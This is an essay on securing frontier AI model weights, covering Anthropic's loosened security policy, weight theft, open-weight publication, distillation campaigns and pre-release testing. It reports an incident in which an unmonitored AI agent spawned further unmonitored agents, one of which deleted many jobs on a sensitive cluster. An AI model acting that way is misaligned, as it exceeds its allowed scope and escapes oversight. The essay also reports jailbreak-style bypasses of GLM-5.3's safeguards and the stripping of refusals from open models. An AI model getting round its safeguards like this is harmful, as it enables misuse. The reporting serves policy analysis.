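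Anthropic has loosened its security promises twice. Until May 2025, its policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats that the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. According to Anthropic's list of changes, the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working under a state's control. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under the standard.

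Anthropic called this revision minor, but the company no longer promised that its defences would hold against the most capable insiders, who are among the people best placed to steal the weights. It still aimed to guard against insiders, and its plans from October 2024 included an insider threat program, simulated insider attacks and fake model weights as bait for intruders.

The second change was broader. Anthropic's policy had committed it to reduce the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The February 2026 rewrite separated the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry and made it responsible only for the plans. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

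Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if careful developers stop to add safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This argument is partly convincing for weight security. A thief who wants a frontier model can target whichever company has the weakest security, so one company moving to SL4 would achieve less than all of them doing so. But when one company's model is well ahead of the rest, a thief has no equally good target elsewhere. Anthropic makes an exception for roughly this situation. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

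### Why the lack of known thefts proves little

The strongest point in the companies' favour is that nobody seems to have stolen a frontier model. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment for governments, says no confirmed public case of weight theft was known as of December 2025. But Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, and Mistral AI confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an unreleased model. Both companies had given the files to outsiders, so neither leak tested their defences against a break-in.

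The known incidents of 2026 also did not expose model weights. In April, Anthropic found that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. They could use the models but never had the weight files, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the access route had been open for several weeks.

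*AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September, participants in a bug-hunting program used Anthropic's Claude to break into ChatGPT. The break-in was partly a success for OpenAI, because bug-hunting programs are meant to find such holes. The method is more worrying, because RAND's 2024 estimates of what a small team could do did not assume the team had AI agents this capable. In October, there was an arrest at OpenAI and an intrusion at Anthropic, but no evidence has emerged that either incident involved access to model weights.

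Another incident at Anthropic shows how a company might miss a theft. An employee whose AI use was not being logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. A theft of weights would not have left the same clue, because copying them leaves the originals in place. Limits on outgoing data might still have stopped or exposed the copying, so the incident doesn't show that anyone could have taken the weights unnoticed.

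Companies may also choose not to disclose the breaches they do find. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details of its technology. OpenAI told its staff, but the public learned of it more than a year later, from the New York Times. The American state laws would not require a company to report a theft of weights unless someone was hurt.

A criminal gang that stole a frontier model would probably try to sell it or demand a ransom, so several years without such a case are modest evidence that gangs have not succeeded. An intelligence agency would want to keep its theft secret, so the lack of known thefts is very little evidence about whether the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop have succeeded.

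### What higher security would cost

To reach a higher level of security, companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and restrict what employees can see, as Rosen explains in Mehta's account. These measures could slow the development of new models, because researchers who have to wait for approval or work without their usual software run fewer experiments. The company may then lose ground to a rival with looser rules. Since a company would bear the full burden of these measures but only part of the harm from a theft, it will tend to choose much weaker security than would be best for everyone.

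That is a good argument for Neuberger's view that governments should require more. A common requirement would place a similar burden on every developer it covered, so none would lose ground to the others by complying. Anthropic similarly argues that its industry recommendations would work best if third parties decided whether each frontier developer had made an adequate case for safety. A national rule would still leave foreign competitors free to move faster, so companies could still make the collective action argument, but it would be weaker.

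Requiring SL5 would probably not be enough, because companies lack some of what they would need to comply. Rosen wants the US government to give them classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. A company that doesn't know how state hackers break in may spend heavily on the wrong defences. Governments can also investigate job applicants and suspected foreign agents in ways that private employers can't.

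Government help has limits too. On the same day as the Financial Times report, the New York Times reported that hackers with suspected ties to China had used an AI tool called Artex to breach sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. If so, even agencies with classified intelligence and thoroughly vetted staff can fail against this kind of attacker. A store of model weights could be easier to defend than an intelligence agency's network, since far fewer people need to use it and it can operate without most outside connections. But this advantage is smaller if the company also wants to sell access to the model.

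## Guarding weights or publishing them

Stronger security is worth its cost only if the weights are better kept secret, and many people in the industry think developers should often publish them instead. The pledges are compatible with either view because they cover only "unreleased" weights. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 and signed the White House commitments three days later without contradicting itself. RAND said in 2024 that securing copies of a published model has no value, and that the decision to publish should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it.

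Meta has since tried both approaches. After years of publishing its Llama models, it offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own service. In August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, and promised an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* attributes the return to open weights partly to customers' rising AI bills and their wish to control the models they use. A company that might later publish a model still has good reason to guard it, because after a theft the company would no longer control whether the weights are released.

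Five of the seven companies that first signed in Washington (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) also signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft posted in July. Anthropic is not on the list. Google and OpenAI generally keep their most advanced models closed, as Fortune (2026) noted in August, so they seem to want the freedom to publish some models and guard others.

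### The case for guarding

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses the same controls it would lose if they were stolen. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the risk of misuse from publishing a dangerous model as irreversible. Even the signatories of the July letter concede that a developer can't control weights after release.

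People often remove the refusals from models they download. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that people had deliberately trained to lack safeguards. Developers can make this harder by filtering the training data, which Casper thinks improves resistance about tenfold. But current techniques withstand at most a couple of hundred steps of training meant to remove safeguards, which is very little work compared with building a model.

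Theft gives an adversary the same power as publication, but without the developer's consent, and it is worse in one respect. When a developer publishes a model, defenders such as hospitals and software makers can get it on the same day as attackers. After a secret theft, the thief has the model but defenders don't, and they don't know to prepare. People who favour publication because it helps defenders should also want unreleased weights to be well guarded.

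Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is a prominent advocate of caution about open models. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, contrasts him with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who wants the United States to develop more open models. Both men have a financial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run either kind.

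### The case for publishing

Some research is impossible without the weights. AISI worries about misuse but uses open-weight models for some of its own safety work. It also says organisations benefit because they can run the model without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change or disappear.

Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives examples of how people use this freedom. A broadcaster in New Zealand is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. These are good reasons to want open models, but they have little to do with the frontier. A model that diagnoses cassava disease could hardly help anyone attack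 a bank and does not need SL4 protection.

The concern about power bears more directly on frontier models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in *Media Monitor*, considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models. A company that holds the only copies of a very capable model decides who may use it and on what terms. It could give researchers and rivals special access and later withdraw it. Publication removes this control, though at first mainly for those who can afford the hardware. Ordinary users benefit later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2025 that models small enough to run on home computers matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

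Supporters also argue that publication helps with security. Signatories of the July letter say that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect. Hugging Face used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks the same systems could stop millions more attacks. Papadatos, of SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. He seems right about hospitals, which often lack the staff to use a new defensive tool even when it is free.

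The signatories add that closed models can be stolen. This argument has some force, because the leading companies' security is probably not good enough to stop a capable state. If a state has already stolen a model, keeping it closed mostly deprives everyone else. But weak security is at least as good a reason to improve security as it is to publish, and publishing the model would also give it to criminals.

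### How much harm publication adds

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and their co-authors argued in 2024 that the debate should be about marginal risk, the harm that open models add to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They found too little evidence to judge it for most kinds of misuse. Bommasani told Tech Brew (2024) that October that evidence of marginal risk had existed for a while for abusive images, many of which came from open models such as Stable Diffusion. He thought questions remained about voice-cloning scams.

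In a 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, credited open weights with bringing more people into AI research and reducing a few large developers' control of the market. It also warned that they could help non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and help hackers find and exploit software flaws automatically. It recommended that the government monitor these risks for now rather than restrict publication.

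The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open-weight models, partly so that the rest of the world would build on American ones. It left developers to decide whether to publish their weights. It also called for agencies to help developers protect their AI from hackers and insiders, so the administration evidently saw no conflict between the two policies.

A year later, the argument had shifted to Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported that Huang's first post on X, in July 2026, opposed a possible American ban on them and shared the open letter. Washington debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla. In October, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that researchers thought China's embrace of open weights was helping it catch up with the United States. The article also noted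 that someone had used Claude, a closed model, in ways that could support biological weapons. People can therefore misuse a model whose weights are secret, but its developer has a chance to notice and cut the user off.

The marginal risk of hacking has probably grown since 2024. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, published GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say the model is strong at autonomously building complete exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 56.

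Blanco also reports a reply from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who notes that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of a publicly attributed attack is weak evidence against the most urgent warnings, because victims often don't know which tools an attacker used and serious intrusions can take months to discover.

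### A lead measured in months

A common objection is that guarding weights is futile because someone will soon publish an equally good model. Several groups have measured how long this takes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a series of estimates, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one leading model in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Who measured it | What they measured | How far open models trailed |
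|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

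The estimates agree fairly well given that they use different tests, but they don't show a steady trend. AISI's estimate of the gap in hacking was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and then narrowed. However, Epoch's later figure is near the top of AISI's new range. AISI had cautioned that open models might not repeat the large jump that the best closed models made in April 2026. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, so its results don't show how any of these models would do against a well-run company.

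A lead of a few months can be valuable. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 came out. Anthropic has an interest in making this delay look worthwhile, but 10,000 is a large number even if many of the flaws were minor. The lead would have been worth much less if someone had stolen the weights in April.

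A head start in finding flaws helps only as far as software makers and their customers use it to install fixes. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public, but had not yet reached users, into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Organisations that take a year to update their systems gain little from a four-month lead.

The published gaps also understate what a thief could gain, because they cover only the time between public releases, and a developer may have a model for months before releasing it. If a developer tests a model in-house for three months and an equivalent open model appears four months after the developer's release, someone who steals the weights on the first day of testing has them seven months before the open model is available.

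Seven months is still too short to prepare for some dangers. Preparing for a new biological weapon could take years, and by then several developers might have published models that could help make one. Guarding weights would delay this danger, but only restraint by the developers of open models could prevent it.

### Copying through the front door

Distillation can copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. A company sends the model a very large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Answers that include the model's reasoning are even more useful. Developers routinely and legitimately distill their own models, and signatories of the July letter ask policymakers not to confuse distillation with misappropriation.

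In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say Moonshot used 18 American models to train its Kimi models. They acknowledge that distillation is also common in legitimate work, but object to the scale of these companies' distillation and their efforts to hide it.

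The agencies describe fake accounts, resellers that strip identifying details, and a grey market of proxies that get around geographic restrictions. When a developer blocked one route, the operators switched automatically to another. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that the agencies worded their claim about Beijing cautiously, saying it was "likely" aware of the campaigns. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment.

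If the agencies are right, an American developer could keep its weights perfectly secure and still lose much of its lead to distillation. But distillation has limits that theft doesn't. The copier needs access to the model, so a model that only staff can use is safe from it. The copier also has to train its own model and risks getting caught while collecting the original's answers. A thief with the weights has the original model at once and can distill from it privately, with no limit on questions.

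A distilled copy may also be weaker than the original. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy head, wrote in an April 2026 memo that such models can appear comparable on "select benchmarks", according to ASIS International. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this description. The model scored 75 percent on a public test of fixing software, against 81 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 42 percent, against 78 percent for GPT-5.5.

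Those figures are at best indirect evidence. The agencies accuse Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus by mid-2026, but that doesn't establish how much of GLM-5.2's ability came from either model. A developer that had only trained its model for the public test would show the same pattern. A weakness in a copy may also be short-lived. Two months after GLM-5.2, Z.ai claimed on its page for *GLM-5.3* that the newer model more than doubled GLM-5.2's performance at exploitation.

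### Testing first, then deciding

RAND's remarks suggest a position between the two camps, in which developers secure every new model, test how dangerous it is, and only then decide whether to publish it. Two developers have done something like this.

OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company trained the model to carry out malicious tasks to see how dangerous someone else could make it. OpenAI concluded that it posed no "substantially" greater danger than existing models and published it. Hundreds of versions without safeguards have since appeared, a possibility OpenAI had accounted for in its tests. But OpenAI judged its own results without outside oversight, and within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published similarly capable models without presenting comparable tests.

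Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It gave selected security partners access during the delay. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

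Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Even much better refusals would not have lasted once the weights were public. The delay probably did more good by giving partners time to find flaws. Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, but two weeks is very little time to fix that many.

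A developer that took this position seriously would have to secure its weights before release about as well as a closed developer with an equally dangerous model. That would be hard for a small company, although it would need this protection for only a few months and could avoid serving customers until release. The developer would also have to test the model with its refusals removed and after further training. CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place, so its misuse results are only a lower bound on what a determined user could get from the model.

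Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got all its gains from later training, during which hacking ability grew faster than the company expected. Others could try similar training on weights that Z.ai had already published in June. A developer therefore has to judge what skilled outsiders might add to the model over several years, which no test on the day of release can settle. It also has to be willing to keep the model closed if the results are bad, even after spending heavily to build it.

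People who accept all this can still disagree about the standard for publishing weights. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with existing models, which is broadly a test of marginal risk. The comparison is reasonable for one release, but each published model raises the baseline for the next. Ten releases that each add a little danger could together add a lot, even if every developer followed the rule. A fixed limit would avoid this, but it might keep a model closed when criminals can already download one nearly as capable.

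They may also disagree about who should decide. A developer that competes by publishing has a reason to find its model safe, while a closed rival has a reason to find it dangerous. Government testers such as CAISI and AISI are better placed to judge, but neither can stop a release in China, where the strongest open-weight models now come from. Even in the United States, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking abilities reportedly does not yet cover open models.
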